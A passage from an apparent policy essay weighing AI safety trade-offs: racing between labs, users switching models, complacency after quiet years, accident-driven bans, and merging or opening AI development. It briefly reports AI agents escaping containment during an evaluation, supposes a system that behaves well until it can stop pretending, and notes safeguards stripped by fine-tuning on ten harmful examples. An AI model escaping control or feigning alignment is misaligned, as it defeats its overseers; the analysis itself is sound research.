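| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows down | Risk if all three adopt that share | Part of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
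|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

In these cases the rivals slow down a little, and one lab's restraint achieves somewhat less than a third of what a common rule would. Most of the benefit comes from the restrained lab's own systems. If that lab cut its research to 0.06% and the rivals stayed at 50%, Gan's hazard figures imply a risk of about 61%, so the rivals' response accounts for only about four of the 18 percentage points by which the risk falls.

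No company is likely to volunteer for this restraint, because a restrained lab would fall far behind its rivals. Under Gan's formulas, it takes 69 months to finish the takeoff while its rivals take about 20, and its chance of winning the commercial prize drops from one in three to about one in eighty.

Rivals don't always slow down when one lab does. If one lab falls back, each of the others becomes more likely to win, which gives them reasons both to slow down and to speed up. A lab with better odds may slow down because it has more to lose from a catastrophe, and because a further improvement in its odds adds proportionally less to its expected payoff. But a month's head start changes a lab's odds most when its chance of winning is near 50%, so a lab that moves from a one-third chance towards an even one has a reason to speed up, since it gains more from each month of lead.

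Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the prize, Π, relative to the rest of a lab's business, B. If N labs start out equal and one slows down slightly, the others slow down too when

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up when the ratio is smaller. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs the prize has to be worth more than three times the rest of the business, with four labs more than eight times, and with five labs more than fifteen. Gan's baseline has three labs and a ratio of exactly three. A very small cut by one lab would therefore leave its rivals' speed unchanged, but the larger cuts in the table push their odds well above one third, where the reasons to slow down are stronger.

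The model cannot be used to test the claim that less careful developers take over, because Gan assumes that all the labs are equally dangerous at any given speed. Under that assumption, restraint by one of three labs lowers the risk from 75% to about 68% even if both rivals respond by racing at the 95% ceiling. But if the restrained lab had been unusually careful and accounted for only a tenth of the total hazard at the start, the same response would raise the risk to about 78%.

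Gan also leaves out foreign rivals and any movement of staff or customers between labs. His results therefore cover only the first route, in which domestic competitors react to a change in their odds. They suggest that this reaction is unlikely to reverse the benefit of restraint unless the restrained lab was much safer than the rest. Supporters of the displacement argument believe that the lab they have in mind is much safer.

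### Talent and investment

Abiri, a law professor, disputes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that countries have to give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that it relies on three false promises: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, speeds up innovation, and makes a country more secure. On innovation, he writes that companies report that well-designed rules make development smoother, and that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty about liability. As an example, he credits environmental standards for cars with creating Tesla and BYD.

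This objection is reasonable against the claim that any safety rule drives developers away, but weaker against the claim that a strict limit on capability would. A carmaker can still sell cars under an emissions standard, but a pause stops an AI company from building its next product. Investors who welcome clear testing requirements might well leave a country that banned large training runs.

Abiri concludes that if capabilities spread within months, a country gains little by dropping its safeguards to get ahead, because its lead won't last. But rapid spread also means that a less careful developer is usually close behind, as the displacement argument requires.

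Companies can threaten to move without doing so. Abiri cites a 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI's chief executive had said the company might leave the European Union if regulation was too strict. OpenAI stayed, which suggests that access to a large market was worth the cost of compliance. Such threats may still persuade lawmakers to weaken a rule before it takes effect.

Careful companies may attract talent. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of particular responsible practices, and competitors became much more interested in a practice after a few candidates cited it as their reason for turning them down. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks the effect is strong, but he is an executive describing his own company's strategy. He also says this approach works better for a company in the lead. A lab that slowed down enough to fall behind could lose some of its influence over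 other labs, along with the revenue that pays for its safety research.

### Users who switch models

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access to AI models can make their use less safe. Most countries lack the chips to train advanced models, so open-weight models are one of the few ways for them to run and adapt AI without depending on foreign companies. Gomes expects that if governments restrict these models and offer no supervised alternative, some people will use unapproved tools in secret, some countries will depend more on foreign cloud services, and some users will turn to providers outside Western regulation.

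His model is a comparison of three policies, with no equations or estimates of how many people would switch:

| Policy | What Gomes expects |
|---|---|
| Restrict access without a supervised alternative | Use moves to informal channels, offshore providers and smuggled chips |
| Restrict access but offer subsidised, monitored cloud services | More use stays where auditors can see it, but determined evaders leave |
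| Allow open weights and build safeguards into chips | Models spread widely, and regulators monitor the hardware that runs them |

The reasoning assumes that people still want the restricted models, that substitutes are available, and that someone was monitoring the original use. The last assumption fails when a company already runs an open-weight model on its own computers without supervision, so switching to another open-weight model makes little difference to oversight.

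Gomes supports the argument with evidence that people evade restrictions. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the consultancy Gartner, 69% said their organisation suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These figures show that evasion happens but give little indication of its scale. An organisation can count towards the 69% even if only a handful of its employees break the rule and the ban stops everyone else. To know whether a restriction backfires, one would have to compare the use it prevents with the use it moves elsewhere, and weight both by their danger.

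Gomes also points out that users can remove safeguards from closed models when a company lets customers fine-tune them (train them further on their own examples). In one experiment, researchers did this through OpenAI's service with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. This weakens the case for restricting only open-weight models. It also means users who leave a closed model may give up less protection than the displacement argument assumes, although a company can still monitor its customers and close their accounts.

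American companies' adoption of Chinese open-weight models might look like displacement. The House chairmen investigated it for seven months, using documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

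The chairmen write that companies choose the models because they are "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive" with leading American systems, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches them on price and performance. These reasons have little to do with safety rules. According to an earlier letter quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation Into National Security Risks* (2026), Airbnb has publicly called Alibaba's Qwen model "fast and cheap". The report attributes the low prices partly to state investment funds, subsidised computing power and developers' willingness to run heavy losses. Most of that price difference would remain without American safety requirements.

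Access restrictions may still play a small part. A committee aide quoted on Slashdot worried that American companies and cyber defenders would have to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones. Customisation is also an ambiguous motive, since it can mean adapting a model to a company's data or changing what the model refuses to do. Adapting it to company data seems much more likely for customer service and inventory. A security company that needs a model to write attack code for testing would have more reason to avoid American safeguards.

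Criminals have the strongest reason to leave American models that have safeguards. The chairmen describe breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Even if safeguards on American models drive away only a small share of users, those who leave could be unusually dangerous. Whether that makes the safeguards counterproductive depends on how much help these users would have had without them. If an American model without safeguards would have helped them just as much, their move to a Chinese one adds no danger.

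### The comparison with carbon leakage

Climate policy raises a similar problem, which economists call carbon leakage. When one country makes emissions expensive, some production moves to countries that don't, and lower demand for fossil fuels in the first country can make them cheaper elsewhere. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the reduction at home. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 20 tonnes, the rate is 20% and global emissions still fall by 80 tonnes.

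Fears that regulation will harm competitiveness have often exceeded the measured effects. Abiri cites a 2017 review in which Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technologies. Those findings concern rules that raise costs, so they are a better guide to testing and reporting requirements for AI than to a pause.

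Leakage also has to exceed 100% before a climate policy makes warming worse, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. For AI, the threshold depends on how dangerous the systems developed elsewhere are. If they are five times as dangerous, a slowdown increases the total danger once more than 20% of the restricted work moves.

Development is also harder to move than use. Training a frontier model requires vast numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and years of investment. A foreign developer can't easily take over that work if export controls limit its supply of chips. Users can switch to an existing open-weight model with only a download and some engineering. Restrictions on use are therefore likely to displace activity faster than restrictions on development, at least for tasks that open-weight models already do well.

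## The case that success breeds complacency

A careful developer may not stay careful, even if no development moves elsewhere. Years without a disaster can persuade people inside an organisation that its precautions are more than sufficient, and can leave the public with no reason to demand stricter rules. Complacent people usually believe they are as careful as ever, unlike developers engaged in risk compensation, who knowingly build riskier systems when safety improves.

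Complacency weakens a company after it has succeeded, so comparing companies at a single moment can't detect the effect. A company could be strong on every measure in the AI Safety Index this year, then become careless within a few years because of the good record those strengths produced.

### How warning signs come to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term *normalization of deviance* in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. The term describes how an organisation comes to treat a breach of its safety norms as normal because no disaster has followed. On her account, the engineers and managers who approved the launch were competent, believed it was safe, and did not knowingly risk lives to keep to the schedule.

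*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) takes four mechanisms from the research on such failures. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who urge caution have to prove that something is dangerous. False assurance means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Structural secrecy arises when an ordinary division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Oversight weakens as regulators grow used to trusting the companies they regulate.

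Production pressure and false assurance both contributed to the Challenger disaster. For years, engineers had documented erosion of the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and every flight that survived the erosion made it seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, argued against flying because the forecast was below freezing and the seals might fail. But the launch had already been delayed several times, and by then anyone who wanted to stop had to prove that flying was unsafe. Managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts.

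A clean record is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence when disasters are rare. Barkett and colleagues therefore go a little too far in calling the inference from a clean record to safety logically invalid. NASA lost Challenger on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a one in 25 risk of disaster, the chance of completing the first 24 safely would have been 38%. If the risk had been one in 1,000, the chance would have been 98%. Those 24 flights therefore favoured the lower risk by only 2.6 to 1, and the seal damage found after some of them was evidence for the higher one.

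In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor partly melted down. For years, operators had worked around minor faults informally, without systematically reporting or analysing them. When the valve stuck, the instruments gave contradictory readings, and the operators, who had trained only for the faults they expected, misunderstood what the reactor was doing. Relevant safety information never reached anyone who could act on it. Scholars more often blame the plant's complexity, which Barkett and colleagues consider compatible with their own explanation.

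Boeing's 737 MAX is the clearest case of weakened oversight. To compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing put larger engines on an old design and added software, called MCAS, to correct their effect on handling. During development, engineers expanded the software's authority and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly, and both crashed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis and certification. Decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of checking its work, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

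The FAA's trust is an example of a trade-off between two of the conditions for safety, because a company's good record weakened the government's control over it. Production pressure, by contrast, can exist without any record of success, and it damages many precautions at once, as racing does.

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are already operating at AI developers:

| Mechanism | What Barkett and colleagues see at AI developers |
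|---|---|
| Production pressure | Rivalry between companies, and between the United States and China, makes any test that could delay a release look like an obstacle |
| False assurance | When a model passes its tests and causes no incident, people take this as proof that both the model and the tests are good |
| Structural secrecy | Safety teams, product teams and leaders have different information and incentives, and safety findings may not affect decisions about release |
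| Weakened oversight | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, and outsiders lack the expertise to check them |

Barkett and colleagues consider AI developers worse placed than NASA or Boeing, because they are young organisations working on systems that are harder to inspect. But the comparison has weak points. Independent oversight of AI has never been strong, so past success can't have weakened it, as happened at the FAA. AI developers also employ many people who study these risks. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the field is far more self-aware than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulator were at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

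### Why three disasters give no failure rate

Studying only disasters, such as Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, can't show how dangerous the four mechanisms are, because the mechanisms may be just as common in organisations that never have a disaster. Suppose 2% of organisations suffer a disaster in a given decade, and all of those showed the four mechanisms beforehand. If 80% of the others also show them, an organisation with all four has a 2.5% chance of disaster, hardly more than average. If only 10% of the others do, the chance is 17%.

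Barkett and colleagues say their cases establish how the mechanisms operate, "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, including oil and gas, healthcare and rail. This suggests that the process is widespread, in which case most organisations that experience it may never have a catastrophe.

Other research covers organisations that ran dangerous operations for years with few serious accidents, such as naval aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying these "high-reliability organisations" in the 1980s. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described one habit of such organisations as a "preoccupation with failure", meaning that staff treat small errors as possible signs of larger trouble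 and distrust long quiet periods.

These organisations are good evidence that a clean record doesn't have to make people careless. But researchers chose them for their success, so they can't be used to estimate how often such organisations fail. They also get a lot of practice. A carrier crew may land dozens of aircraft in a day and can learn from each bad landing, whereas an AI developer may get little useful feedback about a rare catastrophe.

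Barkett and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require waiting for a disaster: comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies with the events that preceded each revision. Revisions should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but should follow competitors' moves and make the rules more permissive if deviance is becoming normal.

The record so far is mixed. Leading companies have published fuller safety frameworks but loosened their pledges to pause. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised another organisation's live systems, which Barkett and colleagues cite as evidence that the danger is no longer hypothetical. But OpenAI published a report on the escape and paused after incidents that year, which looks more like learning than complacency.

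The proposed test also can't easily separate complacency from racing. Anthropic had promised to reduce its risks whatever its competitors did, and it openly gave competition as a reason for dropping that promise. That decision resembles the knowing trade-off that Vaughan rejected as an explanation of Challenger. To isolate complacency, researchers would need to find companies that relaxed their rules after periods without incidents even though competition had not increased.

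### Evidence that includes the quiet years

Banking offers a much larger sample, including years without crises. The economist Hyman Minsky argued that financial stability is destabilising because people take more risk when they see little of it around them. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer tested this idea in *Learning from History* (2018), using data from 60 countries over as many as 211 years. The data cover about 3,700 country-years and 259 banking crises.

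They measured risk by how much a country's stock market moved from month to month, known as its volatility, and compared each year's figure with a trend calculated only from earlier years. The level of volatility did not predict crises once they controlled for factors such as inflation and public debt, but long periods of unusually low volatility did. For each percentage point that volatility had averaged below its trend over the previous five years, the chance of a crisis starting rose by about one percentage point. This effect is large because a typical OECD country has a banking crisis only about once every 37 years.

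The timing of the effect is consistent with complacency. A single calm year had a smaller effect, about 0.6 points, and ten years had an effect of about 0.8 points. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that calm has to last several years to change people's expectations, but eventually stops seeming unusual. In shorter datasets, they found that lending and banks' debts relative to their capital both grew after calm periods.

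The data also suggest that competence and recent experience offer some protection. Countries with better political institutions had fewer crises, as the common-factor view would predict, and so did countries that had had a crisis in the previous five years. The same data therefore contain evidence of both a common factor and a tendency for calm periods to make later crises more likely.

The study doesn't prove that complacency was the cause. Cheap credit, for instance, might calm markets and encourage risky lending at the same time. Some of the extra risk may have been deliberate, because banks' risk models allow larger positions when measured volatility is low. Banks and AI developers both face pressure to take profitable risks, but the banking data don't measure how quickly an AI developer would become complacent.

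Evidence on individual companies is thinner. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied 146 drug companies, a third of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, according to Avnet's *Never Again…*, an account by one of the researchers. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, which the researchers took as a sign of less effort on innovation. Their paper *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015) describes a cycle in which an error pushes a company towards safety and the company later drifts back.

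UT Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) lists complacency after a long period without serious errors as one possible cause of the drift, along with staff turnover, reorganisation, pressure from investors and new leadership. A company can forget what it learned from an error because the people who remember it have left, even if the remaining staff have not become complacent.

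Research on space launches suggests that organisations learn more from failure than from success. CU Denver reported that Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found organisations retained the lessons of failed launches for years, while what they learned from successes was "often fleeting". According to *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, other studies based on historical records mostly agree that organisations learn from failure, but fieldwork inside organisations gives more reason to doubt it. *Driven to Distraction* (2022) calls the overall evidence inconclusive and even conflicting.

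### How quiet years can undo part of a safety gain

A simple model with invented numbers shows how complacency could affect the risk of accidents. Each year, a careful developer has a 5% chance of an accident and a careless one has a 30% chance. An accident always makes the developer careful the following year. After a year without an accident, a careful developer has a 20% chance of becoming careless, and a careless developer stays careless.

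Over the long run, this developer is careful in 61% of years. It is always careful in the year after an accident, but has only a 55% chance of being careful after a year without one. Yet a careful developer is much more likely than a careless one to be careful the next year (81% against 30%). Someone comparing companies over two years might therefore conclude that care sustains itself, and miss that a developer is less likely to be careful after a year without an accident.

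Now suppose a new safety method halves the chance of an accident for careful and careless developers alike:

| | Before the new method | New method, only accidents alarm people | New method, prevented accidents alarm people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in which the developer is careful | 61% | 43% | 61% |
| Average chance of an accident in a year | 14.7% | 9.6% | 7.3% |

If only real accidents make the developer careful, the method reduces accidents by about a third instead of a half, an offset rate of 30%. But if a larger disaster can happen only in careless years and the method does nothing to prevent it, that disaster becomes about 46% more likely.

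The loss disappears if people react to a prevented accident as strongly as they would have reacted to the accident itself. This is a good argument for reporting near misses. Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting modelled on the American aviation system. They also want developers to work out before each release how it could lead to disaster, and to release a system more widely only when there is positive evidence that doing so is safe.

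### The accident that never happens

Preventing accidents may also affect what the public demands. Cappelen and colleagues, who treat AI safety as layers of protection, describe four "survival stories". Humanity could survive because AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy it, either for scientific reasons (a technical plateau) or because the world bans the necessary research (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful AI is developed, humanity could still survive because the AI's goals give it no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or because people can detect and disable any system that would (oversight).

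They think accidents are one of the most plausible routes to a ban, and explain the difficulty with what they call the Crucial Scenario. In 2030, an AI system is about to destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop AI development. By 2040, developers have built a stronger system that can bypass the 2030 technology. They release it, and it destroys humanity.

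In this scenario, successful oversight in 2030 prevents a ban that might have saved everyone in 2040. Cappelen and colleagues call this a hidden opportunity cost of safety research. They don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen, because preventing one saves lives and may barely change the chance of a ban.

Their own method of estimating risk gives a sense of how much complacency could increase the chance of destruction. They multiply the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If a safety programme prevents so many accidents that the chance of a ban falls to 25%, the chance of destruction rises to 9.4%, unless the programme also makes lasting oversight more likely. To offset this increase, the programme would have to raise the chance that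 oversight works from 50% to 67%.

The scenario also depends on developers continuing to build stronger systems after 2030. Cappelen and colleagues expect this because, as long as existing systems cause no harm, researchers will look for ways to make them more powerful. Even developers with perfect control of a system could probably gain a lot of power by giving up a little control, and Cappelen and colleagues think this temptation could be overwhelming in the long run.

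Cappelen and colleagues add that most safety measures depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and that even small risks accumulate. But they consider a period of a few thousand years, and a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe adds up to only about 5% over fifty years. Someone mainly concerned with the next few decades therefore has less reason to accept their pessimism about oversight.

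### Objections to relying on accidents

Cappelen and colleagues propose "accident leveraging", or working to ensure that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban on dangerous research. They write that people who take this idea seriously may have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for accidents over laws that require a licence before release, because liability prevents fewer accidents.

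Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely in the hope of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that this would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch they can fix, and a very large one might come too late. There might be no warning, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also have little credibility afterwards.

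In their published reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they don't support causing accidents or allowing them, in the morally relevant sense of failing to give help that people would ordinarily expect. They want more resources to go toward using accidents that have already happened to bring about effective policy. This answers the objection for campaigners who prepare for accidents while still trying to prevent them. It is less convincing as a defense of the suggested preference for liability laws, because someone who chose a weaker law in order to have more accidents would be counting on people getting hurt.

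The philosopher Vredenburgh describes a regulator who believes that only an accident could create enough support for a ban, and who therefore doesn't require significant safety measures. On some moral views, this regulator uses the victims merely as a means to protect others. A regulator who keeps the rules loose only to promote economic growth would avoid that charge, but would need luck for an accident to be severe enough to produce a ban without being catastrophic. The reply by Cappelen and colleagues doesn't directly address this objection.

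Vredenburgh also points out that some dangers build up without producing early failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had gradually reduced their cash reserves, but a bank that ran short could borrow from others. Because the system absorbed small shocks, no failure prompted stricter rules, and the system became fragile enough for a large shock to break it. If AI makes essential institutions fragile in the same way, people will have no early accidents to learn from. Central banks responded to the crisis by making greater use of stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar measures for AI.

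Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on anger about jobs. They argue that rapid automation could unite workers across borders behind a ban, and that companies would find it hard to dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch. They accept that this might mean speeding up automation in the short run, which could also encourage authoritarian politics or increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI. Cappelen and colleagues reply that labour unrest has usually delayed automation rather than stopped it, and that unrest in one country does little to change policy in another. They also note that the more widely an economy uses AI, the harder AI becomes to remove.

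### Whether disasters lead to good rules

Cappelen and colleagues give examples of accidents that changed policy. The Hindenburg disaster, they say, ended the development of airships, and Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made nuclear reactors harder to build. Nobody was injured at Three Mile Island. Cappelen and colleagues also note that cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, but neither has led to a general ban. The number of deaths therefore doesn't determine the response.

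They suggest that an AI accident would be most likely to lead to a ban if it were large, clearly caused by AI and hard to prevent with a small change to the system. Many accidents would not meet the last two conditions, because people tend to blame human error or look for a quick repair. *Driven to Distraction* raises the further concern that failures caused by human error take up much of an organisation's limited attention.

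These examples come from memorable accidents, so they have the same weakness as the case studies of organisational failure. Nobody can calculate from them how often a serious accident leads to a lasting restriction. Soares's example of COVID shows that even an enormous shock can produce a poor response.

A strong reaction to an accident can also be the wrong one. The response to nuclear accidents may have caused deaths from air pollution, if electricity companies burned more coal because reactors had become too hard to build. Similarly, a ban on the kind of AI system that caused an accident might not cover a more dangerous kind.

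In *AI Safety*, written with Josh Dever, Cappelen and Hawthorne were more doubtful about the power of accidents. They called it "somewhat naive" to hope that a severe first failure would persuade people to give up dangerous AI forever, though they admitted that they had no decisive argument against that hope.

Even a good response to a disaster may not last. NASA reformed its safety organisation after losing the shuttle Challenger, but it grew used to insulating foam breaking off and hitting the shuttle during launch, which led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. A permanent ban on dangerous AI would have to last far longer than the 17 years between those disasters. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that none of their successful examples has restrained a technology for close to a thousand years.

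## The case that openness and central control each ease one danger and worsen another

A ban on dangerous AI would last only if someone had the power to enforce it, and whoever held that power could abuse it. Another condition for safe AI development is therefore that no small group of people ends up with unchecked power. Measures that help governments control AI can make this condition harder to meet, while spreading AI widely can make it harder to control.

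*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes this as a conflict between control and distribution. Control means reserving the most advanced models for governments or trusted parties, keeping research secret and restricting open-weight models. It helps prevent misuse and loss of control of AI. Distribution means giving many people access to AI and making its use by governments and AI companies more transparent, which helps prevent concentrated power. The author, who has ties to OpenAI and Harvard, thinks neither extreme would work well but worries more about too much control.

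### What each side fears

The case for control is clearest for biological weapons. Many people may already be able to get the materials and equipment, so a lack of knowledge could be the main thing stopping them. An AI model that supplied the knowledge would remove that obstacle, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The essay leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in biology. But because open models keep improving, it predicts that restrictions will only buy time, and says governments should use that time to detect new viruses earlier, develop vaccines faster and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

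The case for distributing strong AI models widely is that AI could make it easier for a government to abuse its power. A government needs many people's cooperation to do this, and officials can leak, refuse or resign. AI systems might do none of these things if a government told them to go after its political opponents. Courts and legislatures have also been slower than the executive to adapt to AI, so they may struggle to check a government that uses it. The author would rather give strong models to oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens than rely on AI systems to resist abusive orders, partly because a system working in a classified setting would know too little about the wider situation.

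The two aims don't always conflict. In cybersecurity, the author expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, since a small hospital could have AI agents install updates and watch its network around the clock. Wide access would then reduce the risk of both misuse and concentrated power.

Some people would reserve the most powerful models for national security and for AI companies' own research. The author replies that these are the riskiest uses, and that a company able to trust a model with training its successor should also be able to make a public version safe. This is only partly convincing, because a model that is safe among a few hundred vetted engineers may not be safe among a billion strangers, some of whom will try to misuse it. The author accepts that the two settings expose a model to different attacks, but points out that failures can be easier to miss in a closed setting.

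Monitored access is a possible compromise. A North Korean intelligence officer loses nothing by asking a model for help if it merely refuses, but he may not ask if he expects the developer to detect him. To protect privacy, one proposal is to have AI monitors read users' conversations under strict rules about what they may report, with no access for human staff. Whoever writes those rules would have considerable power, so someone independent would have to audit them. Monitoring could work for models that companies run on their own computers, but not for open-weight models that people run privately. CFG, a European think tank, says open-weight models prevent power concentration but require strong defences against misuse.

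### Merging developers into one project

One way to stop companies racing each other is to merge them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, concludes that this would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain.

They think a merger might reduce racing only modestly. Governments could regulate separate companies instead, and teams within a single project might still compete. Rivalry also gives companies reasons to publish safety research and look for flaws in each other's systems, and a merger would remove those reasons.

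Merging American AI developers into a single project would pool their computing power, which might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and American leaders who had justified their merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but foreign spies would have more reason to attack it.

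Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as secretly training AI systems to be loyal to the merged project's leaders. The project would have less commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would also work more closely with the US government than any one of several separate companies could, which would leave fewer independent centres of power to resist a coup.

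A merger therefore involves a trade-off between careful deployment and the dispersal of power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that several competing projects have an 80% chance of deploying carefully and a 90% chance of leaving power dispersed. If these are independent, the chance of both is 72%. If a merger raises the chance of careful deployment to 90%, it improves the chance of both only if the chance of dispersed power stays above 80%. A well-designed project that kept power dispersed with 85% probability would raise the chance of both to 76.5%, but a badly designed one that let that probability fall to 60% would lower it to 54%.

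Davidson and Hadshar likewise think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters much more than the number of projects. They add that good versions of the two are probably correlated, because both depend on the US government doing its job well, so competence is again a common factor. Their preference also depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and someone who thought it much higher would have more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for less racing.

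They suggest limiting a single project to the first, most expensive stage of training and to safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Either design would put one body in charge of the most dangerous step while leaving much of the market competitive. But a project with enough power could ignore its own rules. Competing companies have to sell their products to survive, whereas a single project would share its models only as long as the policy lasted.

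Shared governance might make the rules harder to ignore. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries developed communications satellites. The United States and eight allies would found it, and members would ban all frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five other founders for a major decision, and the other founders could not act without it.

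The proposal also includes physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that no country could simply take a complete copy. These measures would be harder to override than a voting rule. However, computers running a model need its complete weights, so dividing them protects a stored model better than one in use. According to the proposal itself, the United States also might not accept the kill switches.

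Shared governance would protect members from one another better than it would protect outsiders. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI progress accelerated enough. The joint project would give cooperative outsiders a share of the profits and access to some models, but very little say in its decisions. Some of the conflict is therefore inherent in any project powerful enough to prevent competition. The project's design mainly affects how many people would have to cooperate to abuse that power.

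### Publishing capability findings

Developers could also stay separate but share what they learn. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about how to make AI more capable. In his model, this removes the reward for being first, because all the labs work from the same frontier.

If one of three labs does more research, all three reach each stage earlier. None improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, so they no longer compete for it.

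Sharing a frontier also stops the labs from ignoring the harm they cause each other. One lab's extra research then moves the frontier only a third as far as the same increase by every lab would, so the lab's benefit from earlier arrival shrinks to a third. Because the lab also counts a third of the danger, it weighs benefit against danger as the whole industry would.

In the baseline, the chance of catastrophe therefore falls to 6%, the same as under a common rule. But nobody has to limit the labs' speed, because the labs no longer have a reason to race.

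In practice, publication would fall short of this ideal. If labs publish late, each finding gives its discoverer a head start. Under Gan's formula, a six-month head start would raise a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 44%, while one month would raise it only to 35%. Labs would also have an incentive to keep their most valuable research private. Gan notes that transparency needs enforcement, and distinguishes it from monitoring how much computing power a lab devotes to safety, which makes no findings public.

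Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model. A foreign developer could read all the American labs' published findings and publish none of its own. The American labs could not get ahead of one another, but they could all fall behind the foreign developer, so they would have a reason to race again. If they slowed down anyway, the foreign developer could use their findings to overtake them. A shortage of chips might hold it back, though it could learn from some of the findings how to manage with fewer.

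Publication therefore makes it easier for domestic labs to be careful but harder for their government to control who builds advanced AI. Much of this conflict is unavoidable as long as foreign rivals stay outside the arrangement, because a secret shared by thousands of engineers at competing companies is hard to keep from another country, and nobody can make a published finding secret again.

The labs could share findings only with each other, with audited access that records who reads what. Gan says that limiting publication to domestic labs would also require limiting foreign access. But a closed group that shares all its research would have some of the same problems as a merger, because outsiders would find it harder to compete with the group and to see what it was doing.

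Bringing foreign developers into the arrangement would address the problem more directly, because they would have to publish too. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* cites a plan by the AI Futures Project that combines control over AI development with total research transparency and broad access to AI. The essay's author was pleasantly surprised that such a plan could spread power as well as concentrate it. The plan would still need rivals to agree to take part and some way to check that they weren't hiding their best work.

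### Revealing how far each rival has come

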